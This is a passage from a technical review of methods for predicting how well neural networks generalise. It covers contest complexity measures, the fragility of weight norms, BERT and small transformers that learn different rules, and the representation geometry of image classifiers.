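I = Σ p(V_g, V_μ) log [p(V_g, V_μ) / (p(V_g) p(V_μ))]

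where the sum runs over the four combinations of signs and p is the share of pairs with each. If knowing one sign is no help in guessing the other, I is zero.

Conditioning on depth means sorting the networks into groups of equal depth, computing I from the pairs within each group and averaging over the groups. Dividing this average by the average of −Σ p(V_g) log p(V_g), the highest value any measure could reach, puts the result between 0 and 1. The task's score is again the lowest value over all choices of up to two hyperparameters, and is multiplied by 100 for publication.

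Suppose four shallow networks have gaps of 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, and a measure gives them values of 2, 4, 1 and 3. Four deep networks have gaps of 15, 16, 17 and 18 points, and values of 12, 14, 11 and 13. The measure correctly orders all 16 pairs of a shallow and a deep network, and 6 of the other 12 pairs. That is 22 out of 28, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.57 and, without conditioning, a score of 25. But within each depth, the measure correctly orders only three of six pairs, as expected by chance, so conditioning on depth gives a score of zero. The final score is the lowest value, so it is also zero.

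If a measure orders the same share of pairs correctly in every group, a share of 65% gives a score of about 6.5 and 77% gives about 23. The score ignores direction, so a measure that orders every pair backwards scores 100. Kendall's τ would be −1 in that case, and Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, lists the ability to reveal a reversed relationship among τ's advantages.

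### The winning entry

Natekar and Sharma (2020) won with the method in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. They multiplied two numbers, one for how well a network's representations cluster by class and one for how well the network handles blended images.

The first is the Davies-Bouldin index. Let Sᵢ be the typical distance between a layer's representations of class i and their average, and let Mᵢⱼ be the distance between the averages of classes i and j. For k classes,

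index = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ

The maximum picks out the class that is hardest to separate from class i. If the representations of dogs and of cats typically lie 1 unit from their own averages, and the averages are 4 units apart, the index is 0.5. The index rises to 1 if the averages are 2 units apart. Doubling every activation doesn't change the index, which helps when comparing different architectures.

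Natekar and Sharma reasoned that a network with tight, well-separated clusters has probably learned what the images in a class have in common. On the CIFAR-10 networks of Task 1, the index scored 25.22 on the third-from-last layer but 1.76 on the first. Their general-purpose version still uses the first layer, because they found it the most suitable for networks of different depths. They expect early layers to detect mostly edges and simple shapes, so this version's success only weakly supports their explanation.

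The second number is the network's error rate on a test called label-wise mixup, which averages two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel. Ordinary mixup, a training method, also blends images from different classes, but a network trained without it may handle those blends badly however well it generalises, so same-class blends are a fairer test. They also expose memorised mistakes, since a network that has memorised one particular lorry as a dog will probably misclassify a blend of that lorry and a real dog.

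Most of the entry's success came from mixup. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (Schiff, Quanz and colleagues, 2021) gives scores for the mixup test alone that average 16.8 on the four final tasks. Multiplying the mixup score by the index raised the average to 22.9. Blending the activations of the first hidden layer instead of the images gave an average of only 0.8.

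### Margins and response curves

A margin is the distance from an example to the nearest decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. Finding it exactly is impractical in a large network, so researchers usually approximate it by

margin ≈ (fᵢ − fⱼ) / ‖∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ‖

where fᵢ is the output for the correct class, fⱼ the output for a competing class, and the denominator is how fast their difference changes as the example moves. If "dog" leads "cat" by 3 and the lead shrinks by at most 2 per unit of movement, the boundary is about 1.5 units away. One can measure this distance between images or between a hidden layer's representations of them.

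Ordinary margins in image space predict generalisation poorly, even though larger margins should leave more room for variation in new images. Mouton and colleagues found an average Kendall's τ of only 0.24 between these margins and test accuracy, with negative values on two of the eight tasks. For margins in the first hidden layer, τ was 0.51. Image-space margins probably do poorly because almost every image has a decision boundary nearby in some direction in which real images never vary. In MNIST, for instance, the border pixels are always black, so a boundary that an image can cross only by changing them is irrelevant to new digits.

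Their remedy, the constrained margin, measures the distance to the decision boundary only along the few directions in which the training images vary most (between three and eight, depending on the dataset). This raised the average τ to 0.66. When they used directions with less variation, the margins became less predictive, and on Task 1 the correlation turned negative. However, the measure is less reliable for comparing networks of different depths. In Task 1, the relationship between margin and accuracy differs between networks with two convolutional layers and those with six.

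Schiff and colleagues extended mixup from a single blend to a whole range. They increased the share of the second image from nothing to one half and plotted accuracy along the way, much as cumulative ablation plots accuracy while removing units. Their Gi-score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality, compares this response curve with that of an ideal network that stays at 100%. With the range of blends rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and C(a) as the area under the accuracy curve up to a,

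Gi = 2 ∫ (a − C(a)) da, from 0 to 1

Suppose one network stays at 100% for half the range and then drops to 60%, while another drops to 60% at the slightest blend. Both would score 60% in a test at the strongest blend, but their Gi-scores would be 0.10 and 0.40. Over all eight tasks, the best version of the Gi-score averaged 21.41, almost the same as the winning entry's 21.43. Combining it with the ordinary mixup test raised the average to 23.62.

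### Good on some tasks and bad on others

The averages in this table follow from the scores on each task:

| Task | Class clusters × mixup (winner) | Hidden margins on blended images | Gi-score with mixup | Constrained margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.04 | 39.37 |
| 2 | 32.05 | 47.33 | 38.08 | 51.12 |
| 4 | 31.79 | 43.22 | 33.76 | 21.48 |
| 5 | 15.92 | 34.57 | 20.33 | 5.12 |
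| **Average, 1 to 5** | 19.9 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 29.3 |
| 6 | 43.99 | 11.46 | 40.06 | 30.52 |
| 7 | 12.59 | 21.98 | 13.19 | 12.60 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 1.48 | 10.30 | 13.54 |
| 9 | 25.86 | 20.78 | 33.16 | 51.46 |
| **Average, 6 to 9** | 22.9 | 13.9 | 24.2 | 27.0 |

Natekar and Sharma had also developed the margin measure in the third column. It did far better than their winning entry on the first four tasks, but its average fell by more than half on the final tasks. Two measures from Morwani and colleagues, who came fifth, also reversed in rank. A margin that allows for small disturbances at every layer scored 12.79 on the public tasks and 2.50 on the final ones. A measure of how strongly noise in one layer disturbs the next rose from 2.66 to 6.51, the best score of the five measures they entered in the final.

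Small changes in the networks can affect scores as much as a new dataset does. Tasks 4 and 5 differ only in batch normalisation, yet the constrained margin scored 21.48 on one and 5.12 on the other. The winning entry scored zero on the CIFAR-10 networks of Task 1 and 25.86 on those of Task 9, which have a different architecture and were trained on randomly altered images.

The constrained margin has the best average on the final tasks, but this depends heavily on Task 9. Without that task, its average would be 18.9 and the winning entry's would be 21.9.

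Several of these measures use little information from inside the network. Mixup, the constrained margin and the Gi-score on blended images all concern how the output responds to changes in the image. In an extreme case, a 2022 study that Mouton and colleagues describe used an image generator to produce an artificial test set. Accuracy on the artificial images predicted generalisation very well but does not help explain it.

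### Are the measures fragile?

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile, meaning they change drastically after small adjustments to training that barely affect test error. Their main example is the path norm. To compute it, one squares every weight, multiplies the squares along each path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. They also divide the result by the square root of the number of training examples.

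They trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, a popular alternative, at the same learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was near 0.1 and rose and fell as the training set grew. When Adam's learning rate was reduced to 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude with more data. Test error differed little between the three set-ups.

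The path norm, which should rise with test error, can even fall when the task becomes harder. On MNIST, a ResNet-50 trained with SGD had a test error of 2.2% and a path norm of 2,980. When Zhang and Louis scrambled the pixels of the training and test images separately, the SGD network's error rose to 46% and its path norm fell to 117. Training with Adam on the original images gave a similar error, 1.6%, but a path norm of only 0.173.

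To compare measures, they trained networks with 28 combinations of learning rate, optimiser and stopping rule, with eight seeds each, for three architectures and two datasets. They took all pairs of runs whose test errors were within 1 percentage point and computed

spread = median of |log C − log C′|

where C and C′ are the values of the measure for the two runs. Raising e to this power gives the factor by which the measure typically differs between networks that generalise about equally well:

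| Measure | Spread | Typical factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| Tolerance of noise in proportion to each weight (a PAC-Bayes measure) | 0.084 | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of each layer's maximum stretching factor | 65.5 | about 10²⁸ |

These figures need careful interpretation because the spread depends on how the measure is expressed. Taking the cube root of the path norm would cut its spread to a third without changing the order of any two networks. It would be fairer to compare the spread among equally good networks with the difference between good and bad ones. Stability alone is also not enough to make a measure useful. The number of parameters is perfectly stable, but a classical capacity measure closely related to it scored zero on both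 public tasks of the contest.

Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a good measure ought to respond to the choice of optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function a network learns. They reply that a measure should respond only when the predictions change. Their optimiser experiments cannot fully settle this, since networks with equal test error can still get different images wrong. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using networks that normalise the output of every layer, so that multiplying the weights by a constant does not change what the network computes. They proved that training such a network with an exponentially growing learning rate, and weight decay adjusted to match, produces the same function at every step as training with a fixed rate, but with larger weights. When they trained networks this way, test error barely changed, while the path norm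 and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude. Large changes in at least these measures can therefore be unrelated to generalisation.

A second objection is that newer measures already correct for the size of the weights. Zhang and Louis reply that several corrected measures still change direction after mild adjustments to training. In their table, however, the noise measure that accounts for each weight's size varies by only 9%, and the inverse margin by 23%. The case against measures in general is therefore weaker than the case against the path norm.

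They did not test the measures that did best in the contest. Mixup error, the constrained margin and the Gi-score on images depend only on the function that the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing that function cannot affect them. The Davies-Bouldin index does not change if all of a layer's activations grow by the same factor. These measures might still change with the optimiser, and the contest results cannot rule this out either, because none of the eight tasks varied the optimiser.

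Zhang and Louis instead favour a bound on test error calculated from the architecture and the training data. It depends on how likely a random function is to fit the training set, where the architecture determines the probability of each function. The bound correctly ranks MNIST as easiest, followed by Fashion-MNIST and then CIFAR-10. But it ignores the trained weights, so it gave the same value, 0.101, for four ResNet-50 runs with test errors between 1.4% and 2.5%. Ignoring the weights makes the bound stable, but it also means the bound can't explain why networks with the same architecture and training data generalise differently.

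### Choosing among many measures

Reporting the best of many measures creates a selection effect even when the networks come from several tasks. Suppose 40 measures are equally good on average over all possible tasks, but their averages over any four tasks vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 40 would then typically appear about 11 points better than it is, but would be no better than the others on four new tasks. Adding more networks to the same tasks doesn't remove this effect, because part of the variation comes from which architectures and datasets the tasks include.

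Besides comparing measures, Natekar and Sharma chose between layers, between two ways of reducing the size of the representations, and whether to compare each class with its nearest neighbour or with all the others. Schiff and colleagues scored eight versions of their curves, and a larger number of combinations, on all eight tasks, which were public by then. One combination scored 24.84 on Task 1 and only 1.64 on Task 4. Because they held back no tasks, it is hard to tell how much of their best average comes from choosing among so many versions.

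Scores on held-out tasks are fair for any measure that its designers fixed beforehand. Without these tasks, the drop in the score of Natekar and Sharma's margin measure from 31.6 to 13.9 would have gone unnoticed. The top score in a contest is less reliable, because the winner is chosen as the best of several entries on four particular tasks.

The constrained margin has better support in this respect. Mouton and colleagues made their choices using only the first four tasks, and the average score fell only slightly on the other four, from 29.3 to 27.0. But other researchers had already published results on the final tasks. Anyone designing a new measure can learn from those results which ideas work, so the tasks gradually lose their value as a test, as a reused set of images does. A new collection of networks, trained with several optimisers and kept private until the measures are fixed, would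 test the constrained margin properly and show whether it is fragile.

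## Language networks that match on the test set but follow different rules

The contest ranked networks by their error on images like those in their training sets. But two networks can learn different rules and still have almost the same test error if the rules agree on ordinary data. The difference appears only on data where the rules disagree.

### One hundred BERTs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) gave an early demonstration that language networks can match on the test set but follow different rules. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

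Accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on the 9,815 pairs that researchers normally use for evaluation. All 100 networks were right about 6,526 of the pairs, and all were wrong about 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The networks differed most on pairs where this gives the wrong answer:

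| Type of pair | Example (the first sentence does not imply the second) | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
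| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The random choice of sentences cannot explain this variation. Even with only 100 pairs of a type, it would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, but the observed standard deviation for the swapped pairs was 17 points.

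Over all five types, the networks scored between 5% and 55%. The top score is better than guessing, because every network also got at least 93% of pairs right when the words overlapped and the first sentence did imply the second. Averaged over the two kinds of pair, the best network scored at least 74% and the worst at most 52%. Answering "implies" every time would score 50%, so the best networks use some grammar and the worst use hardly any.

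MNLI accuracy mostly doesn't reveal this difference, because these networks score within 1.2 points of one another and some of that spread is random variation between seeds.

### Where the BERTs differ inside

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the difference in the weights of the same 100 networks. They moved in a straight line from one network's weights to another's and measured how far the loss rose above the level expected from the two ends:

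barrier = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, L is the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, and α runs from 0 to 1. There was little or no barrier among the five networks that did best on the overlap pairs, or among the five that did worst, but the loss rose between the two groups. The networks therefore seem to occupy two separate basins, or low regions, of the loss.

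Juneja and colleagues also grouped all the networks by a version of this barrier, without using HANS. The grouping predicted accuracy on the overlap pairs much better than sharpness did. They found similar basins in networks that judge whether two questions mean the same thing.

The groups also differed somewhat in MNLI accuracy, so the ordinary test can partly distinguish them. The networks that relied on word overlap tended to do better on another part of HANS, so which group generalises better depends on the test. That part tests whether a network wrongly accepts any complete clause of the first sentence as true. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept.

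To find the layers responsible, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, used stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. They took the ten best and the ten worst networks on the overlap pairs. Stitching two networks from the same group hardly affected MNLI accuracy. Stitching across groups was also harmless in the early layers, but accuracy dropped clearly when more than three-quarters of the layers came from the first network. CKA also separated the groups in these later layers. (The paper states that CKA was higher between groups than within them, which would make the groups more alike. This is probably a slip, since it contradicts the paper's conclusion.)

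The networks appear to share most of their processing and diverge near the end. This comparison used only ordinary sentence pairs, but Brown and colleagues had already sorted the networks by their HANS results and did not test whether stitching could sort unlabelled networks.

A network can generalise without a separate mechanism for doing so. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) examined a model's subnetworks, the parts that remain after some components are removed. Several subnetworks matched the full model's accuracy on the ordinary test set but generalised very differently. All those that generalised shared a core of attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions in the text, but this core did not generalise on its own.

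### Brackets: counting or nesting

A network trained on English could learn too many different shortcuts for anyone to list them all. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a task with two known rules. The input is a string of up to 40 brackets, and the network answers true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

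| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `(()())` | true | true | training and ordinary test |
| `(())))` | false | false | training and ordinary test |
| `())(()` | true | false | out-of-distribution test only |

In the last string, the running count of opening minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. It ends at zero, which satisfies the counting rule, but the −1 breaks the nesting rule. Because the training strings satisfy both rules or neither, a network can fit them perfectly by following either one. On the 1,000 out-of-distribution strings, a network that always answers "true" is counting, and Li and colleagues score it as 0% accurate. A network that always answers "false" is applying the nesting rule, and they score it as 100% accurate.

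Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer and three levels of weight decay, using 15 seed combinations per setting. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. Mapping the networks by their out-of-distribution answers showed a counting cluster, a nesting cluster and an unexpected third cluster of 18 networks. On out-of-distribution strings, these 18 answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one, which gave them about 55% accuracy. They cannot have used this shortcut on ordinary strings, where it fails on many false examples. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on ordinary strings.

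The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that a network follows a rule either completely or not at all. A quarter of the networks (66) counted perfectly, 28 reached at least 90% on the nesting rule, and only three followed the nesting rule without exception. Only 53% of the networks settled near either rule during training.

### Finding a hierarchical head

An attention head gives each position in the input a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Li and colleagues looked at the weights each head assigns at the end of the string, where the network produces its answer. They call a bracket a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to and including that point. In `(())))`, the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets goes 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, so the last two brackets are violations.

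A head tracks the violations in a string if a single threshold separates their weights from all the others. For example, if the violations have weights of 0.30 and 0.40 and the other weights are 0.05, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.10, a threshold of 0.2 separates them. The head also qualifies if the violations have the low weights and everything else has the high ones. A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks the violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of bracket. Researchers can check this using only ordinary strings, but they need to know the nesting rule to know what to look for.

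Most of these heads are one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always give more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads give more weight to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and to the other brackets if it isn't. Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

### How well the heads predict the rule

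No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the other 180 networks, 96% of those with such a head applied the nesting rule to most out-of-distribution strings. However, only 68% of the networks that applied the rule had such a head.

Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a network learns, so the heads might only reflect those settings, much as the ablation curves of the 200 image classifiers reflected their learning rates. Li and colleagues tested this on networks held out from the analysis. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other network, which is 0.5 for guessing.

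| Predictor | Held-out networks with familiar settings | Held-out networks with an unseen setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If the settings are familiar, there is little need to look inside the network, since the settings alone predict the rule better. The heads become useful when the combination of depth and weight decay is new. But the simple statistics in the second row, such as the largest attention weight, predicted the rule slightly better than the heads did, even though they take no account of nesting. This weakens the argument for interpretation, because the prediction did not depend on understanding what the heads compute.

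### Question formation

The second population avoids the problem of varying settings because its 79 transformers, with six layers and about 19 million parameters each, differ essentially only in their seeds. They turn statements into questions, a task that also has two candidate rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second produces the correct English question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The training questions contain only cases where the rules agree.

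Li and colleagues searched the first three layers of the 79 networks for an attention head that, just before the question begins, puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. They found one in 59 networks, and 76% of these mostly followed the main-clause rule. Of all the networks that followed the rule, 85% had such a head.

These percentages imply the following counts:

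| | Main-clause rule | First-auxiliary rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

The head's presence helps predict which rule a network follows, since 76% of the networks with it follow the main-clause rule, compared with 40% of those without it. But guessing "main clause" for every network would be right for 53 of the 79, and using the head raises this only to 57.

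Some of the errors may come from the labels. Li and colleagues used the training procedure from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). Qin and colleagues had trained networks on this task with 50 seeds for each mixture of data. All their runs had perfect accuracy on ordinary sentences, but in some runs out-of-distribution accuracy kept swinging throughout training. In the others, it settled at almost 0% or almost 100%. If accuracy was still swinging in some of the 79 networks, the rule that Li and colleagues recorded for them depended on when training stopped.

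Qin and colleagues also showed that the training data influence which rule the networks learn. They trained the networks to copy statements as well as to form questions. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", all 50 seeds failed to learn the main-clause rule. When all of them had one, most seeds learned the rule. Mixtures of the two kinds of statement produced more unstable runs. The seed therefore matters most when the data do not clearly favour one rule.

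### Heads that predict a rule without producing it

To test whether hierarchical heads produce the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on the rule fell in networks with violation-detecting heads but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. The violation-detecting heads therefore supported the rule and the sign-matching heads suppressed it, although both types were about equally good signs that a network followed it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing its attention with its average pattern, gave the same result.

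However, Li and colleagues classified the heads in this experiment by their behaviour on out-of-distribution strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as they did to predict the rule, ablating either type tended to reduce accuracy on the nesting rule. The two classifications differ because heads can change their behaviour; a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings favoured violations on the out-of-distribution ones. The experiment shows that a head can be associated with a rule and still work against it, but it is weaker evidence that the heads used for prediction do so.

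In the question-forming networks, ablating the heads changed out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and in-distribution accuracy stayed perfect. The heads predicted which rule a network followed, but the network could apparently apply that rule without them. Other components may have taken over their role.

An ablation that seems harmless on ordinary data may not be harmless on other data. In the bracket networks, ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects out of distribution. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, which is partly to be expected because the effect on ordinary strings barely varied. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

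### Is a causal explanation necessary?

Li and colleagues argue that interpretability research should aim to predict behaviour on new inputs, whether or not the features it uses cause that behaviour. They point out that geneticists can link red hair to a different response to painkillers without claiming that hair colour affects pain. Similarly, an attention pattern may reflect the rule a network has learned without causing its behaviour. A pattern that does so reliably is enough to warn users that the network may fail.

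Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, give evidence for the opposite emphasis. They predicted which answers from a language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be correct. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two limits. One algorithm for this checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers first located the part of the model's activations that carries the result of such a check. They copied activations from one question into another and confirmed that the answer changed as it would if the model used this algorithm.

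Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the same operation to copy the intermediate result from a new question into several old questions that the model answered correctly. If the resulting answers match the algorithm's, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is right.

They compared counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with linear probes. On price questions like those used to develop the methods, a probe on the last word of the question had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. Over five tasks and ten kinds of change, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight cases and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

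Part of this advantage comes from the method rather than the choice of causal features. A fairer test is to train the same kind of probe on both sets of features. Averaged over the ten changes, probes on the causal features reached 0.78 and probes on the last word reached 0.71. The causal features were still better, but by less than in the main result, and there was almost no difference on the four changes to the less well-understood tasks.

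The method also requires some knowledge of how the model solves the task. For multiple-choice questions on mixed subjects, where Huang and colleagues knew little beyond the format, causal methods did not clearly predict correctness better than the model's confidence did. They also found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answers but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its answer is right. So activations that affect the answer are not always good predictors of correctness, which supports part of Li and colleagues' argument.

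The two studies do not really contradict each other, because they predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole network follows by comparing it with many others, while Huang and colleagues predict whether a given model's individual answers are correct. Li and colleagues also did not compare causal and non-causal features as predictors. A correlation across a population is useful as long as new networks resemble the old ones, but it can weaken quickly when they don't, as the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 on unseen settings shows. Changing a network's behaviour, and not just predicting it, requires knowing the cause.

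### Circuit stability

Another approach examines whether a model handles all versions of a task in the same way. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) starts from the idea that a model that uses a different procedure for each input length will fail at some length, because it can hold only a limited number of procedures.

Sun first measures how much each connection between a model's components matters for a task:

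c(e) = average of [L(model without connection e) − L(intact model)]

where L measures performance and the average is over the task's examples. The full list of these values is the model's "soft circuit" for the task. A task can be split into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and each subtask has its own soft circuit. If the same connections matter most in two subtasks, the Spearman correlation ρ between their lists is high. Stability is the average correlation over random pairs of subtasks. If there are several ways of splitting up the task, the lowest average counts:

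stability = min over ways of splitting the task of [average ρ(c, c′)]

A model is ε-stable if this number is greater than ε.

In the first experiment, Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model, added two numbers of one to eight digits each, with one subtask for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. Sun linked subtasks whose soft circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, which produced roughly five families, including one where the first number was longer and one where the second was. Since a + b equals b + a, a model that had mastered addition should treat these two families alike. Gemma treated them differently, and its accuracy sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points when the lengths of the two numbers were swapped.

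The number of families depends heavily on the cut-off. At 0.4 there is only one, and 80% of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. To check the grouping, Sun mapped the circuits without a cut-off and found similar clusters. Sun also reports that accuracy within a family declines smoothly with the number of digits (R² above 0.99), but the fitted curve has three adjustable constants and only eight data points, so a close fit is easy to get.

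In the second experiment, phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated expressions made of "true", "false" and logical operators. If the only operator is "not", extra brackets never change the answer, but the model used different circuits with and without them, and adding them reduced its accuracy by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", the circuits differed again, which Sun considers appropriate because brackets can change the meaning of such expressions. Accuracy was much more stable in this case.

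The stability score alone therefore does not predict generalisation. The same kind of difference between circuits is a fault in one case and correct in the other. Researchers must use their knowledge of the task to decide in advance which to expect, because otherwise they can make almost any result fit.

Sun's last experiment used two larger models, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b, which judged whether statements about sport were plausible. Asking the models to reason step by step improved their accuracy and made their circuits more stable. But here Sun split the questions at random, so the subtasks did not differ systematically. Sun acknowledges that the score mostly reflects how much the circuits vary from one sample of questions to another.

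*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) supports the same conclusion for arithmetic. It reports that when a model uses overlapping circuits for two formats of a problem, it is more likely to generalise between them. The paper offers no theory of why this happens or when it should fail. It also does not identify what the shared units compute, so the model could be using the same units for a different procedure in each format.

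### From small models to large ones

The bracket and question tasks avoid the main difficulty of sorting networks by test error. Two networks that follow different rules can differ by almost 100 points, so luck with the test examples does not matter. The models are also small enough that researchers can train hundreds of them, vary their settings and keep some back for testing.

These advantages depend on knowing the candidate rules. Li and colleagues knew both rules, so they could look for heads that track violations of the nesting rule and build a test where the two rules disagree. For most things a large language model does, nobody has a list of the rules it might be using, and it may use a mixture of them, as many of the bracket networks seem to have done.

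Researchers rarely train many copies of the same large model. Huang and colleagues and Sun mostly compared many inputs within one model at a time, which avoids training more models but cannot show whether the same mechanism would predict failures in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined what carries over between models trained from nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Attention heads that attend to the preceding word or word fragment appeared at about the same point in training in all of them, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions in the network varied much more. Researchers who find a head in one model therefore have to identify its counterpart in another by what it does rather than by its layer and number.

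Even this may not be enough in larger models, where a single head is likely to matter less, as Li and colleagues note. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures from a model's internals as a significant challenge.

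## Image classifiers: the geometry of representations and performance on new classes

For photographs, nobody has a list of candidate rules like the two for brackets. Researchers can instead measure the shape of a network's representations without identifying the rule that produced it. Several studies report that this shape predicts how well image classifiers perform, but they seem to disagree about whether compact representations are good or bad.

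### The cloud of points for one class

If a network's last hidden layer has 512 units, it represents each photograph of a dog as a point in a 512-dimensional space. The points for all the dog photographs form a cloud, which researchers call a class manifold. Its radius is the typical distance of the points from their centre. The cluster index in the 2020 contest compared this spread with the distance between classes. The manifold's dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the points vary, about one for a cloud shaped like a pencil and two for one shaped like a pancake.

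The participation ratio expresses this as a number. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the points along the cloud's main axes,

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64 / 32, or 2. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100 / 66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is along one axis.

The participation ratio counts only straight directions, so a wire coiled into a spring can have a ratio close to 3. Its intrinsic dimension, which accounts for curvature, is 1, because one number is enough to locate a point along the wire.

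### Intrinsic dimension and test error

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated intrinsic dimension from each point's two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the points are spread evenly over that small distance in d dimensions, μ has the probability density d·μ^−(d+1), and the best estimate from N points is

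d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

In one dimension, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, it is only about 7% further away, because there is much more space just beyond the first neighbour.

They applied this method to 14 networks pretrained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets. Using about 2,000 training images drawn from all the classes, they found that the dimension of the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 in the deepest ResNet to about 25 in AlexNet. Its correlation with test error was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the ResNets. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, the dimension rose in the later layers instead of falling.

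Test error ranged from about 6% to over 20%, and chance in the choice of test images explains little of that range. But the 14 networks come from only three families, and the ResNets differ in depth. Greater depth could lower both the dimension and the error without either affecting the other.

The estimates also need careful interpretation. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) notes that all earlier studies found variation between layers. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimates rose to a peak of between 100 and 120, then fell. A ReLU network can stretch and fold a surface but can't raise its true dimension, so the rise must partly reflect the distances at which the method examines the points. Ansuini and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for real data always depend on this scale.

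### Neural collapse

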